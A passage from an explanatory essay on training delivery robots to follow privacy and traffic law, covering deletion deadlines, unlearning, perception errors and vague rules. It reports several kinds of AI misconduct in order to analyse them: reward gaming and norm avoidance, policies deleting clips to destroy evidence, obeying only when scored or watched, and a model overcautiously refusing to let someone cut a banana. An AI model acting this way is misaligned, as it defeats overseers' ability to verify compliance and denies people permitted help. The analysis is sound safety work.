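An ordinary computer rounds this weight to zero, so no penalty it can represent would be large enough. A discount factor of 0.999 gives about 10⁻¹¹³, which is still too small in practice. For the penalty to keep half its weight, the factor would have to be about 0.9999973, and the policy would then have to account for events several days away when choosing each wheel movement.

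Removing the discount does not help either. The episode ends when the robot reaches the customer, after about 600 steps, so the later penalty never enters the total that training maximises. The engineers could extend the episode to three days, but that is as long as 432 ten-minute trips, and the learning algorithm would have to work out which of a quarter of a million actions had led to the penalty.

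### Bringing the penalty closer to the decision

The robot makes two decisions about a clip, whether to save it and when to delete it, and each needs its own repair.

For deletion, the engineers add each clip's age and purpose to the robot's state and make deletion an action. The purpose determines the time limit, so software can calculate the deadline when the robot saves the clip:

delete_by = time of recording + limit for that purpose

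The violation specification is then ◇(stored ∧ overdue), where "overdue" is true once the current time is past delete_by. *Mission-Aware Attestation Envelopes for Time-Critical Autonomous Action* (2026), a study of vehicle communications, also calculates each deadline in advance and stores it as data, because its time limits vary from case to case and the temporal logic it considered accepts only constant ones. *Modeling and Managing Temporal Obligations in GUCON Using SPARQL-star and RDF-star* (2025) similarly uses timestamped events to represent deletion duties, such as a duty to delete data within 30 days of a request.

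If the robot loses 1 point for each second a clip is overdue, the discount factor no longer matters for deletion, because at the deadline keeping the clip loses a point in the next second while deleting it loses nothing. The penalty continues until the robot deletes the clip. This matches the temporal logics that *Governing Governance* (2017) describes, in which an obligation persists until someone discharges it. Engineers can teach this without simulating three days by starting some training episodes with clips that are already 71 hours and 59 minutes old.

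The policy could also avoid the penalty by deleting everything immediately, including records the law requires. Each record therefore needs a "keep_until" time as well, with a penalty for deleting it earlier.

The penalty for storing a clip should apply when the robot saves it, so that discounting does not reduce it. For example, the robot could lose 0.2 points per identifiable person per day of planned storage, so saving a clip of two people for three days would lose it 1.2 points. With only this penalty, the robot would never save anything. Suppose one hard stop in 50 leads to an injury claim, and the company values a clip of such an incident at 100 points. A clip of a hard stop is then worth 2 points on average, so the engineers can deduct 2 points for any hard stop without a clip. They should not instead add 2 points for saving one, because the robot would learn to brake hard in front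 of people to collect the reward.

The engineers also need a contrary-to-duty obligation for clips the robot should not have recorded. If it films a man who has objected, it must promptly erase his image. Blurring counts as erasure in European practice if nobody can reverse it. Failing to erase the image needs its own penalty, and erasing it must not cancel the penalty for filming him. Otherwise, the robot could learn to film people who object and blur them afterwards.

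### One clip from recording to erasure

The robot still loses 5 points for each second it films someone who has objected. It has ten seconds to blur that person's image and then loses 1 point a second until it does.

| When | What happens | Deadline | Points lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monday, 17:00:00 | The robot brakes hard for a jogger and saves a clip, which also shows the man for one second | Clip: Thursday, 17:00 | 1.2 for storage, 5 for filming him |
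| Monday, 17:00:12 | The robot blurs the man, two seconds late | His image: Monday, 17:00:10 | 2 |
| Monday, 17:01 | The storage system files the braking log, without images | Log: one year | 0 |
| Tuesday, 10:00 | The jogger reports a twisted ankle, and an employee puts the clip on hold | Clip: when the claim ends | 0 |
| Thursday, 17:00 | The original deadline passes, and the storage system keeps the clip because of the hold | Unchanged | 0 |
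| One year later | The storage system erases the braking log | None | 0 |

The robot receives the full 8.2-point penalty in the first 12 seconds, while it can still learn from it. The later decisions depend on a calendar and on an injury claim that the robot has no information about.

### Why the storage system should delete

Deletion should not depend on the robot's learned policy, because the deletion deadline can arrive while the robot is charging, broken or stolen. A storage system needs only to compare two times, and an inspector can check that rule by reading it. Training a neural network to make the same comparison adds a chance of error and has no advantage. *Towards an Enforceable GDPR Specification* (2024) cites several tools that enforce timed rules in ordinary software while it runs.

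The robot also cannot reach every copy. *GDPR Anti-Patterns* (2019) reports that deletion at Google Cloud could take up to 180 days, because data spreads across caches, disks, tapes and backups in different places. A company can reduce this problem by encrypting each clip with a separate key and destroying the key at the deadline, which makes every encrypted copy unreadable. It must also keep the keys out of long-lived backups.

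A policy that can delete clips may also learn to destroy evidence. If employees review the video and deduct reward for bad driving, the robot gains by deleting the clip before they see it. Even erasing wrongful recordings as required may destroy evidence, since a person who objected to being filmed may want the clip as proof that the robot filmed them anyway.

The argument for giving the policy some role is that it can act quickly. The robot may be the first to detect that it has filmed someone who objected, and waiting for an employee would leave that person's image on the disk overnight. The robot can flag the image so that the storage system locks it at once and erases it after checking for holds and complaints. The robot also needs a local copy of the deletion timer because it may lose its connection.

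### What remains for the policy to learn

The policy still has to decide whether to save a clip, at what resolution, and what to send to the rest of the fleet. With the penalties above, saving the jogger's clip loses 1.2 points and not saving it loses 2, so the robot saves it. If ten people were identifiable, saving the clip would lose 6 points, so the robot would not save it. But if the robot could blur the other nine before saving, it would lose only 0.6 points, so it would learn to blur the bystanders and leave only the person it braked for identifiable.

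The same storage penalty can apply to each copy the robot sends. If another robot needs to avoid a blocked kerb ramp, the first can send the ramp's location without a penalty, so it has no need to send video of the people standing there and be penalised again. Engineers should hard-code the retention of the braking log rather than leave it to the policy, because the law requires the log to be kept.

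### Footage that trains the next policy

Many learning algorithms keep a replay buffer, a store of past observations, actions and rewards that they sample repeatedly during training. A buffer of a million steps, a common size, holds more than 11 days of experience at one step a second. A robot that learns on the street and stores camera images in such a buffer will keep people's faces well past 72 hours, even if the storage system deletes every saved clip on time.

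The engineers can attach the same deadlines to the buffer, which limits it to 259,200 steps. The policy then loses its few examples of rare events, such as hard stops, after three days. To keep them, the engineers could rebuild each scene in the simulator with invented pedestrians. According to an article on robot training carried by Mondaq, a robot trained entirely in simulation may process no personal data. The article recommends storing raw footage separately from derived movement data and deleting the footage sooner. Movement, device and session data may still identify someone after faces are removed.

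If a notice told people that a fleet's robots were filming for navigation and safety, the company should not assume that it can use the same footage to train a later model. Training is a separate purpose, so it needs its own legal basis and deletion date.

### What remains after deletion

If a policy has already learned from a clip, deleting the clip does not change the network's weights, the numbers that training adjusted. *High-Dimensional Statistics* (2026) seems to overstate privacy laws when it says they require companies to remove every trace of deleted data from their models. According to the Mondaq article, India's data protection law does not prescribe a general duty to retrain a model after a deletion request. In Europe, under the EDPB's Opinion 28/2024, a model trained on personal data is not automatically anonymous. Its status depends on the case, including whether someone could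 extract personal data by querying it.

A robot model can reveal whether a particular recording was in its training set. *Membership Inference Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) tested this on models that turn camera images and spoken or written instructions into robot movements. The attacks worked well even when the attacker could see only the robot's actions. If the recording came from someone's doorstep, such an attack could reveal that a robot had been there, though it would not recover a face. The study covered models fine-tuned on smaller datasets, so it does not show how much a delivery policy trained mostly in simulation would leak.

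Machine unlearning tries to remove the influence of particular data from a trained model. The most direct method is to retrain the model without that data, which takes a lot of computation. Unlearning is also harder to define for a robot that learns as it works. If the robot had not learned from a clip recorded on Monday, it would have driven differently on Tuesday and recorded different data, so removing only that clip does not recreate what would have happened. *Machine Unlearning as Private Retroactive Algorithms* (2026) treats a related problem in general terms, as removing one operation from the middle of a history whose order matters.

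Methods that need less computation adjust the existing model. *Reinforcement Unlearning* (2023) removes what an agent learned from a whole environment, which might be a private courtyard whose owner withdraws permission. *TrajDeleter* (2024) removes the influence of individual trajectories, or recorded runs, on agents that learn from a fixed dataset. It makes the agent perform worse in situations linked to the deleted run while preserving its performance elsewhere, and it includes a separate test of whether the agent has forgotten the run. The paper reports that this works efficiently. However, if a woman asked the company to forget a run past her house, the robot might then drive badly on the pavement outside.

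Recent work on robots has focused on removing behaviour rather than a person's data. *VLA-Forget* (2026) edits several parts of a model, because unwanted behaviour can come from its vision, its choice of actions or the link between them. Changing only the vision component may leave the learned action in place. *Sparse Feature Policy Unlearning Mitigates State Hallucination in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) removes recurring errors while trying to preserve successful behaviour. These methods might help a company correct a robot that has learned to nudge people, but they don't show that a model has forgotten a particular pedestrian.

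Even perfect retraining may not protect privacy. *Protecting the Undeleted in Machine Unlearning* (2026) shows that for some tasks, if an unlearning method meets a definition that perfect retraining satisfies, an attacker who controls a few participants can reconstruct almost all the training data. The attacker can learn about other people from how the model changes after a deletion. Nobody has shown that this result applies to a delivery policy. *High-Dimensional Statistics* concludes that researchers still poorly understand how accurate most unlearning methods are and how to certify that they work.

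A company therefore does better to keep identifiable footage out of training than to rely on removing its influence later. If it must use such footage, it can retrain the policy every three months on the data it still lawfully holds, so that a deleted clip influences the policy in use for three months at most. The new network must start from random weights and must not be trained to imitate the old policy, because copying the old weights or behavior would carry the clip's influence forward.

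## What if the robot misreads the scene or the rule can be read in several ways?

Every encoding described so far depends on labels such as "told", "permitted" and "barred". A label can be wrong because of a sensor error, or because the engineer defined it in a way that a court would reject. *Legislating World-Model-Based Planning with Legal Reasoning* (Waldner, Kantaros and colleagues, 2026) measured both problems in one small experiment with a simulated robot arm.

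### A cube and a forbidden cell

The arm pushes a 9-centimetre cube across a grid of nine cells, each 13.3 centimetres wide, to the cell opposite its starting point. The centre cell is off limits at first. A yellow sign requires the arm to push the cube into a yellow cell. If the cube has stayed out of the centre until then, the sign turns green and the cube may enter the centre. Otherwise, the sign turns red and the cube must stay where it is. If the cube enters the centre unlawfully, a contrary-to-duty obligation requires it to move to the nearest legal cell. The rules are written in defeasible deontic logic, the same family of logic that Neufeld's theorem prover uses.

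The arm finds the cube only through a camera. A learned world model predicts how the scene will look after each possible push, and two components called probes read the cube's position and the sign's colour from the prediction. The planner builds a tree of plans up to three pushes long and checks each push against the rules. The arm carries out the first push of the chosen plan, and then the planner plans again.

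The researchers compared three ways to treat a predicted violation. One agent ignored it. Another priced it, choosing the plan with the lowest value of

J + λ × (number of violations)

where J is the distance left to the goal and λ is 6.7 centimetres, half the width of a cell. This agent crossed the centre whenever the crossing gained more than 6.7 centimetres of progress per violation. A third agent pruned every push with a predicted violation from the tree. Each agent made 400 runs.

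| Treatment of a predicted violation | Cube reached its goal | Run obeyed the centre-cell rule |
|---|---|---|
| Ignored | 99.8% | 11.3% |
| Priced | 95.8% | 44.8% |
| Pruned | 66.2% | 65.5% |

Under the full set of rules, the pruning agent complied in 64.7 per cent of runs, 5.9 times as often as the agent that ignored the rules. The penalty agent did worse, but it was tested with only one, fairly low penalty. By the break-even rule, a higher penalty would probably have deterred more crossings. The drop in success under pruning overstates the effect of pruning itself, because much of it came from the red sign, which froze the cube after a violation.

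The agent did respond to the law as it changed. When the sign prohibited the centre, the pruning agent moved the cube in on 7.4 per cent of the decisions where it could have, compared with 53.5 per cent when the sign permitted it. In a second experiment, the researchers added a rule in the middle of each run that ordered the cube back to its starting cell. The cube was in the centre then in 152 of the 400 runs, and in 112 of those it had a green permission that the change revoked. Under the duty to leave, the agent moved the cube out by the next step in 114 of the 152. A delivery robot would be in a similar position if a city withdrew its permit halfway through a delivery.

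### When perception supplies false facts

Waldner and colleagues tested an "oracle" version of the pruning agent that received the cube's true position from the simulator, to separate perception errors from other failures. It complied in 93 per cent of runs, 28 percentage points more than the original agent. Both versions used the same rules and planner, so the researchers attribute the difference to perception.

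The predicted position was wrong by 3.1 centimetres on average, or 23 per cent of a cell's width. A cube centred in its cell has only about 2 centimetres to spare on each side, so an average error can make an illegal push look legal. One prediction in ten was off by at least 6.7 centimetres, and one in a hundred by at least 19 centimetres, which is more than a cell's width.

False facts also triggered duties that did not apply. The rules required the pruning agent to leave the centre cell 129 times, but in 68 of those cases the cube wasn't in that cell. More than half of the agent's repair duties were therefore for violations it had never committed, and a compliance score does not measure this wasted effort.

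The researchers then made the planner treat the cube as larger than it was. A margin of 4 centimetres raised compliance from 64.7 to 88.7 per cent and also raised the success rate. But a fixed margin cannot cover the largest errors, because a margin of 19 centimetres would leave the cube no lawful position on a grid 40 centimetres wide. Waldner and colleagues suggest conformal prediction, a method that uses past errors to calculate bounds that hold in a chosen share of cases, but they have not tested it here.

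These error sizes are a poor guide to the errors a delivery robot's cameras would make. The study used one cube with its rotation locked, and ran only in simulation. The planner took 12.5 seconds to choose each push. It also compared predicted outcomes as it ran, whereas a policy trained by reinforcement learning is fixed before the robot encounters the scene. The basic problem should still apply to delivery robots, because any legal test that relies on a camera for its facts will sometimes get them wrong.

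### A pedestrian the detector misses

Suppose a rule requires the delivery robot to stay half a metre from people. If its detector misses a pedestrian, the label "person within half a metre" stays false, and a shield that relies on the label lets the robot continue. If the same detector scores the training runs, the policy learns that it can pass this person closely without penalty.

A detector will probably miss some groups of people more often than others. For example, it might detect 95 per cent of people on foot but only 70 per cent of wheelchair users. With a 5-point penalty for each detected violation, the robot would lose an average of 4.75 points for passing too close to a person on foot and 3.5 for passing too close to a wheelchair user. If it gains 4 points by squeezing past to avoid a 40-second wait, it will wait behind people on foot and squeeze past wheelchair users. Nobody chose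 that policy, and the company's violation count would not reveal it, because that count relies on the same detector.

As with the "film" label, the engineers can score the simulated robot using people's true positions while giving the policy only the detector's readings. The penalty is then 5 points for both groups, which gives the policy an incentive to slow down wherever the detector tends to miss people.

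A safety margin helps when the robot has detected someone but misjudged where they are. On a pavement 2 metres wide, a robot 60 centimetres wide and a person 50 centimetres wide have at most 90 centimetres between them. After the half-metre gap, 40 centimetres remain for error, and a robot with a larger margin could not pass.

A safety margin around detected people doesn't protect someone the detector has missed completely, because the robot has no outline to enlarge. Engineers can instead lower the confidence the robot needs to treat a shape as a person. If the robot loses 20 points for hitting someone and 1 for braking, it should brake whenever the probability of hitting a person exceeds 5 per cent. At that setting, it will also brake for many bins and shadows.

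A repair duty triggered by mistake could be worse on a pavement than on the grid. Suppose a half-metre position error causes a robot to be labelled as in the road at a red light when it is still on the pavement. The robot would then follow the duty to keep moving and drive forward among the people waiting at the crossing. Engineers could require a second sensor to confirm the position before the duty applies, but the check would briefly delay a robot that really is in the road.

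An operator also needs to know whether a failure came from the sensors or from the rules. For each legal decision, Waldner and colleagues logged the rule that applied, the facts behind it and the verdict, then compared the log with the simulator's true state. On a real street, there is no record of the true state. An employee could check the log against a sample of video, but only before the company's deletion deadline.

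### One rule, four scores

Even when the facts are known perfectly, the rule "The cube must not be in the centre cell" has more than one faithful reading. It could refer to the cube's midpoint or to any part of the cube, and it could apply only where the cube comes to rest between pushes or along its whole path. Waldner and colleagues scored the same runs under all four combinations.

| Agent | Midpoint, at rest | Midpoint, whole path | Any part, at rest | Any part, whole path |
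|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignored violations | 35.2% | 13.8% | 13.0% | 11.3% |
| Priced them | 68.0% | 55.7% | 49.7% | 44.8% |
| Pruned them | 97.8% | 94.8% | 83.3% | 65.5% |

The pruning agent almost never breaks the rule under the most lenient reading, but breaks it in a third of its runs under the strictest. This 32-point difference is slightly larger than the improvement from perfect perception. The researchers used the cube's midpoint to decide whether it reached its goal, but the whole cube to decide whether it broke the law. They call this an ad hoc engineering judgement that they could easily have reversed.

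The table probably understates how much the choice matters, because the researchers only rescored the runs. A planner that had to keep only the midpoint out of the centre could have pushed the cube closer to the line.

A rule against blocking kerb ramps has the same ambiguity. If our robot, which is 60 centimetres wide, parks with its midpoint 20 centimetres outside the edge of a ramp, its midpoint is clear but its side covers 10 centimetres of the ramp. It also matters whether the rule applies only where the robot stops or along its whole path. At San Francisco's speed cap, a robot that checks its position once a second travels 1.34 metres between checks, far enough to cut across the corner of a prohibited area without recording a violation.

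A lawyer would probably ask what the ramp rule is for. If it exists so that wheelchair users can get on and off the pavement, the useful measurement is the width the robot leaves free. A 10-centimetre overlap might be harmless on a wide ramp but seriously obstruct a narrow one, and none of the four scores would reflect that difference.

### Words that come without a number

The ban on the centre cell is about as precise as a rule can be, but much of the law is vaguer. Korean law requires that people be able to "easily recognize" that a robot is filming them, and that the filming be "reasonable". Legal philosophers, following H. L. A. Hart, call such terms open-textured because they have clear cases but also uncertain ones. A spoken announcement in a quiet street is easy to recognise, but a pinhead light at noon isn't. A court might have to decide whether a bright light is easy to recognise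 when a passer-by sees it from the side for half a second.

An engineer can settle how to read the rule by setting a fixed threshold. For example, a signal might count as easily recognisable if the light faces the person within 6 metres for at least two seconds. The simulator can calculate this millions of times with consistent results, and an inspector can test it with a tape measure and a stopwatch.

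But the robot can meet this threshold without informing anyone, just as it could flash its light at people's backs. It might show the light for exactly two seconds in sunlight too bright for anyone to notice. The engineer can add a condition about sunlight, then one about sunglasses, and so on. Legislators often choose a word like "reasonable" because they know they can't list every condition.

### Judging exceptions by argument

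Alcaraz's doctoral thesis, *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (2026), proposes a way to decide whether a rule applies. Each interested party, such as a taxi company or the police, supplies arguments about when the rule should apply and specifies which arguments attack which. An argument counts only when the facts support it. A program called the judge accepts every argument that nothing attacks, discards the arguments they attack, and repeats this until nothing changes. When two arguments attack each other, a ranking of the parties decides which one prevails. If the rule still applies and the robot has not complied, the robot receives a violation signal of −1.

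In one of Alcaraz's examples, a rule prohibits stopping on the road, but the company argues for an exception because the vehicle is a taxi. Under the police model, this exception does not apply if a car park within 40 metres has at least ten free spaces, so a taxi that stops beside an almost empty car park breaks the rule.

The Korean notice rule could work the same way. The delivery company might argue that the robot's light was on, and the regulator might reply that the woman was facing away from it. The company could add that the robot also spoke, and the regulator could reply that a passing bus drowned out the announcement. If all four facts are true, both of the company's arguments fail and the robot has broken the rule. Without the bus, the announcement would count as notice.

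After a complaint, an investigator could see which argument decided the case. A single threshold would not show this. But the arguments still rely on chosen numbers, such as the 40 metres and the ten spaces, and "drowned out" would need a noise level.

Alcaraz tested the method on a simulated taxi in a ten-by-ten grid, with two parties and three rules, against driving on the pavement, speeding and stopping on the road. The learner ranks avoiding violations above reward, as Neufeld's agent does. After two million training steps, it avoided violations and scored 77 points out of a possible 79. The judge is fast enough for training, since it took about 6 milliseconds to resolve a graph of 2,000 arguments.

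The agent found a way around the rules in another version of the task, which had no time penalty before the taxi picked up its passenger. A taxi carrying a passenger in the evening counted as late, and lateness excused speeding, so the agent learned to wait until evening in order to drive fast. Alcaraz calls this norm avoidance. Our delivery robot might likewise learn to prefer streets with blocked pavements if an exception let it use the road whenever the pavement was blocked. Every trip would still comply with the rules as written.

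### Asking a language model

A language model can apply a vague rule without a threshold or a list of arguments. In *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety*, Sermanet, Majumdar and colleagues (2025) put written rules, which they call a robot constitution, at the start of a model's prompt, show the model a scene, and ask whether an instruction would violate the rules. One constitution requires the robot to "respect the privacy and property of others", which is at least as open-textured as the Korean Act.

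Models also generated most of their constitutions. Software added a hazard to ordinary pictures of homes and offices, then wrote rules that would prevent harm in the new scene. To improve a rule, a model generated a case in which the rule failed and amended it to cover that case, sometimes repeating this ten times.

The researchers scored each constitution by how often the model's verdict matched people's judgement of whether an instruction was undesirable. They also ran an adversarial test in which the prompt told the model to swap good and bad but still obey the constitution.

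| Rules in the prompt | Normal test | Adversarial test | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83.6% | 33.6% | 58.6% |
| Asimov's Three Laws of Robotics | 85.1% | 65.1% | 75.1% |
| Two-line "good person" rule, amended once | 88.8% | 61.3% | 75.1% |
| 128 generated rules, amended ten times | 87.7% | 80.9% | 84.3% |

The study's headline figure of 84.3 per cent is an average of the two tests. In normal use, the best constitution improved agreement by only about 4 points over no rules, and the two-line rule did slightly better. Even that may overstate the benefit, because without a constitution the researchers asked a vaguer question, whether the instruction was undesirable. The long constitution helped much more when the model's own values were unreliable, but at almost 300,000 characters it is slow to use and hard to review. Amending didn't always help, since ten rounds lowered the average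 for Asimov's laws from 75.1 to 67.7 per cent.

In live tests, a model refused to let someone cut a banana because its constitution protected fragile items. It also objected to cutting an egg, which it classed as a living thing. Sermanet and colleagues treat the banana as a failure of common sense but the egg as a moral question on which people disagree. A delivery robot with a similar model might classify rolling past a café table as an invasion of the diners' privacy. A policy trained on such judgments would learn the mistakes along with the rule.

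*Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?* (Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues, 2025) reports later, harder tests from the same group. Models were given a robot's physical limits, such as the heaviest object it could lift, and asked to point to suitable objects in a picture. They violated the limits in 38.6 to 75 per cent of cases. Three leading models identified the likely injury in written scenarios 92 per cent of the time on average, but on video GPT-5's accuracy was 40 points lower. Gemini 2.5 Pro did best on timing, but its estimates of the last moment for preventing an injury were still off by 0.75 seconds on average, long enough for a robot at San Francisco's speed cap to travel a metre.

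Developers have since replaced these models, so current ones may do better, but the test itself will still be limited. The researchers removed written scenarios on which human raters disagreed, so a high score shows only that a model agrees with people where people agree with each other. The removed scenarios are the ones most like a legal dispute over what is reasonable.

Google DeepMind (2026) has since announced ASIMOV-Agentic, a benchmark that also covers how a robot's reasoning model resolves uncertainty. *ARC* (2026), a proposal for governing deployed robots, describes the benchmark as necessary but insufficient because it doesn't address what a particular robot may do at a particular site. This matters in a place like San Mateo County, where each permit covers one robot at one location, because a model can't work out where the permit applies from a general sense of safety.

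Engineers can also turn the written rule into a formula before the robot runs. *Vision-Language-Action Safety* (2026), a survey, describes SAFE-SMART, a method that translates written safety requirements into signal temporal logic, a formal language for how measured quantities such as distance change over time. The method then checks recorded movements against the resulting formulas. A lawyer could read the formula and object to it in advance. Engineers still have to replace the vague word with a number, so the result is a fixed threshold, but the choice is easier to see.

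For the delivery robot, a language model seems most useful for reviewing recorded or simulated encounters rather than for controlling the robot. It could flag encounters where its result differs from the threshold's. People could then decide which was right and correct the threshold or the arguments before the next round of training.

### Who should choose the reading?

By default the engineer chooses the reading, because the code won't run until someone has. This is quick, and the engineer knows what the sensors can measure. Waldner and colleagues discovered how many readings their rule had only when they built the environment and tried to enforce it, and they point out that a legislator would never do this. But a company that picks its own reading has an interest in the lenient one. It could truthfully report that its robot obeys the rule 97.8 per cent of the time when a stricter reading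 would give 65.5. Two companies on the same street could also read the same law differently, and each would learn whether its reading was correct only after someone sued.

Alcaraz's method does not remove this choice. If the taxi company ranks the parties and puts itself above the police, it wins every tie. One version of the agent also has an adjustable tolerance for violations, and with the tolerance set to one, the taxi cut across a piece of pavement for a higher reward. Choosing the ranking and the tolerance is a legal decision, although both look like technical settings.

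A legislature has the authority to choose, and its choice binds every operator equally. That approach worked well for San Francisco's speed cap. But to define "easily recognize", legislators would have to specify brightness, distance and duration years before they knew what robots would look like, and correcting a bad number would take another vote.

A regulator can revise its guidance faster and can employ people who test robots. Korea's Commission already does part of this job with its guide to filming notices. But guidance may not bind a court, testing takes money and staff, and companies will wait for answers or lobby for convenient ones. Rules also vary between places, so Sermanet and colleagues decline to recommend a universal constitution. They want people to review any constitution before a robot uses it.

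On balance, the regulator is best placed to choose the reading of a vague rule, as long as the legislature states the rule's purpose and the engineers disclose what they can't measure. Waldner and colleagues recommend that each rule come with the measurable version its drafters had in mind. For the kerb ramp, this could be a minimum free width, measured at every moment the robot is stationary, with a stated allowance for sensor error.

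A regulator could clarify "easily recognize" by publishing a few hundred staged encounters with its verdict on each. Some would be obvious, while others would be harder to judge because of sunlight, headphones or a passing bus. Engineers could use any method that reproduced the regulator's verdicts on a second set of encounters, which it kept secret. The regulator would have to hire actors and debate the difficult cases, but it would do this before the robots reached the street.

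## Does a policy that obeyed in training obey in the street?

Suppose the delivery robot matches the regulator's verdict on every staged encounter, including the secret ones, and then films people without notice in its first week of work. The street may contain situations that training lacked, the scorer may have had a flaw that the policy learned to exploit, or the policy may obey only where someone is scoring it. The company needs to know which explanation is right, because more varied training streets, for example, won't repair a flawed scorer.

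### Situations that training lacked

A neural network learns to act in the situations it is trained on. In any other situation, it still produces an action, but training has not corrected that action. Researchers call this mismatch between training and use "distribution shift".

Suppose a policy is trained in a simulator where every crossing light works. In a power cut the real light is dark, so the labels "red" and "green" are both false. The ban on being in the road at red doesn't apply, and the policy has never learned what a dark light means. It might cross as if the light were green, or stay at the kerb until the power returns. Driverless taxis had a similar problem in December 2025. Lung and Carlson (2026) report in *Why are Waymo vehicles failing to stop for school buses?* that cars run by Waymo, Alphabet's driverless-car company, froze and blocked traffic during a San Francisco power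 failure because the traffic lights were out.

Two Waymo recalls may have similar causes. Waymo reported both to the US road-safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA). *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (NHTSA, 2026) describes cars on faster roads that sometimes slowed for a flooded lane but did not stop. In *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (NHTSA, 2026), Waymo disclosed that its cars could drive at speed into freeway construction zones because they gave too much priority to avoiding other hazards, failed to recognise the zone, or both. Failing to recognise the zone suggests that the scene was unfamiliar, while the wrong priority suggests that rules conflicted. Waymo restricted freeway driving while it looked for the causes and began to lift the restriction on 25 June (NHTSA, 2026). None of these accounts describes the training data, so distribution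 shift is only a plausible explanation.

A policy can also exceed its violation budget when every situation is familiar but some are more common than they were in training. Suppose a robot comes too close to someone on 2 per cent of trips along crowded pavements and never on empty ones. If one in ten simulated trips is crowded, it averages 0.2 violations per hundred trips, which is within a budget of 0.5. If four in ten real trips are crowded, it averages 0.8 and exceeds the budget, although it behaves in each situation exactly as it did in training.

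Engineers can reduce these problems by training the robot in more varied simulations and by having it call a person when a scene looks unfamiliar. But a power cut makes the scene unfamiliar to every robot in the district at once, and there may be only a few people to answer their calls.

### Flaws in the scorer

Training increases a score that only approximates the rule. Suppose the robot checks its wheel speed once a second and is labeled "halted" if the speed is zero at any check. A proper three-second halt loses 0.3 points. The policy may learn to reach zero speed just as a check happens and roll on at once, which loses only 0.1. The company's violation count would stay at zero because it relies on the same label, and further training would make the timing more precise.

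In a recent example with a vehicle, Alcaraz's simulated taxi waited for evening so that an exception for lateness would let it speed. The scorer worked as written, but the exception was flawed. The robots that stalled to collect points for compliance exploited a similar gap.

These tricks earn reward during training, so anyone who looks beyond the score can already see them in the simulator. An employee who watched fifty simulated kerb crossings would notice the missing halts. Engineers can also keep a second measure of the same duty, such as time spent at zero speed, and never train on it. If the training score improves while the second measure gets worse, the policy has probably found a flaw in the reward term.

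### Obeying only when scored

Baum, Binkytė and Jahn (2026) argue in *Norms at a Price* that even with a perfect scorer, training on scored conduct cannot distinguish a policy that always complies from one that complies only when it expects to be scored. On their account, the robot learns that rolling over a kerb loses 5 points if the scorer detects it, rather than learning the rule "halt at kerbs".

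Imagine two policies. The constant policy halts at every kerb. The conditional policy halts when it estimates that the trip is probably a scored one, and otherwise rolls on to save time. A trip is scored, in their sense, if conduct on it feeds back into training, a test verdict or a decision about deployment. They write ω = 1 for a scored trip and ω = 0 for any other. Training computes its objective, L, from scored trips alone. If the conditional policy recognises all of those as scored, both policies halt at every kerb on them, so

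L(constant) = L(conditional)

and any update that training computes from those trips is the same for both. The policies differ only where ω = 0, and training never collects data there.

A company might try to catch the conditional policy with disguised tests, such as plain-clothes testers on an ordinary street. Baum and colleagues reply that a disguised test is still a scored trip. Such tests widen the range of conditions under which the policy has to behave well, but a conditional policy could still rely on any cues that distinguish the unscored trips.

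A policy that obeys the law only when its conduct is scored presents a different problem from ordinary distribution shift. Engineers can usually collect data from an unfamiliar setting, such as a street with dark traffic lights, and train on it. They cannot train the policy on unscored conduct, because training requires scoring it. The policy's violations should also consistently help it finish the task, whereas errors caused by an unfamiliar setting go in no particular direction.

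Repeated retraining may make things worse. Suppose the company catches its robots rolling over kerbs outside a school and trains that behaviour away, but never notices them doing it in back alleys. The retrained policy halts outside schools but still rolls over kerbs in the alleys. Baum and colleagues argue that each round of such retraining selects for policies that evade detection, whether or not it improves compliance.

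The paper assumes no hidden goals in the policy and presents no new experiments. Its evidence comes from work on language models, some of which behaved differently when their inputs suggested that their actions would have no consequences.

### Could a delivery robot tell a test from a trip?

This logical point becomes a safety problem if some trips in real use are unscored and the policy can predict better than chance which ones are.

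The assumption about unscored trips holds for any company that fixes its policy before deployment and reviews only complaints. A company could check compliance with some rules on every trip, because software can tell from the robot's log whether it halted at each kerb. For other rules, a person has to judge whether the robot complied, such as whether a passer-by understood the filming notice, and nobody will review thousands of encounters a day.

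Whether a policy can predict when it will be scored depends on the robot. A small locomotion policy might receive joint angles, speeds and a commanded direction. These readings differ slightly between a simulated floor and a real one, so the network could in principle distinguish them. But every training episode was scored, so training never rewarded the policy for behaving differently on the two floors, and it has no other source of information about what a test is. If it breaks a rule in the street, ordinary error is a more likely explanation than the policy detecting that it is no longer being scored.

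Large general models, by contrast, are trained on text, pictures and video before developers adapt them to a robot, and that material includes descriptions of inspections and tests. Such a model might recognise a test course by its fresh cones, or by the same actor stepping off the kerb four times in an hour. Baum and colleagues expect this ability to grow as models improve. A robot won't necessarily use it to break rules, and they offer no robot experiment on the question.

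A robot can also learn to obey only under certain conditions without any concept of being tested. Suppose a company trains a robot on real streets and scores deliveries everywhere, but scores halts at kerbs only on two streets with fixed cameras. The robot's position is one of its inputs. Training will teach it to halt on those two streets and roll on everywhere else, where each halt would lose it 0.3 points. The company can correct this by scoring halts on the other streets too.

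The company can audit the policy's behavior at low cost by choosing trips at random after they have ended. Baum and colleagues warn that anything that distinguishes a logged trip can serve as a cue, but a selection made afterwards gives the policy no cue during the trip. The audited trips are then a fair sample of all trips, and the policy cannot behave well only on those. If the company audits one trip in 50, the penalty for each missed halt must exceed 0.3 × 50, or 15 points, under the break-even rule. The policy may still learn where an audit would fail to detect a violation, for instance on a stretch where the log records too little.

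### How far the argument goes

Many policies can fit the same training data, and the design of the network and the training method favours some over others. This inductive bias may well favour a policy that always obeys, since one that obeys only when scored must also estimate whether it is being scored and switch its behaviour accordingly. Baum and colleagues accept that a bias towards simplicity would have this effect. They add that a large model already responds to context in many ways, so a bias towards reusing existing abilities would favour the policy that obeys only when scored. They take no side, because either way the company cannot certify unconditional obedience from scored behaviour. For a small network trained from scratch, the simplicity argument seems strong enough to make the worry remote.

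Giving the model the text of the byelaw to read on every trip may not avoid the problem. Baum and colleagues argue that the model also learned what to do with such text from scored behaviour, so it may follow the text only where doing so was rewarded in training. Detectors that look inside the network for signs of conditional behaviour have a related problem, because engineers usually check them against behaviour they have observed.

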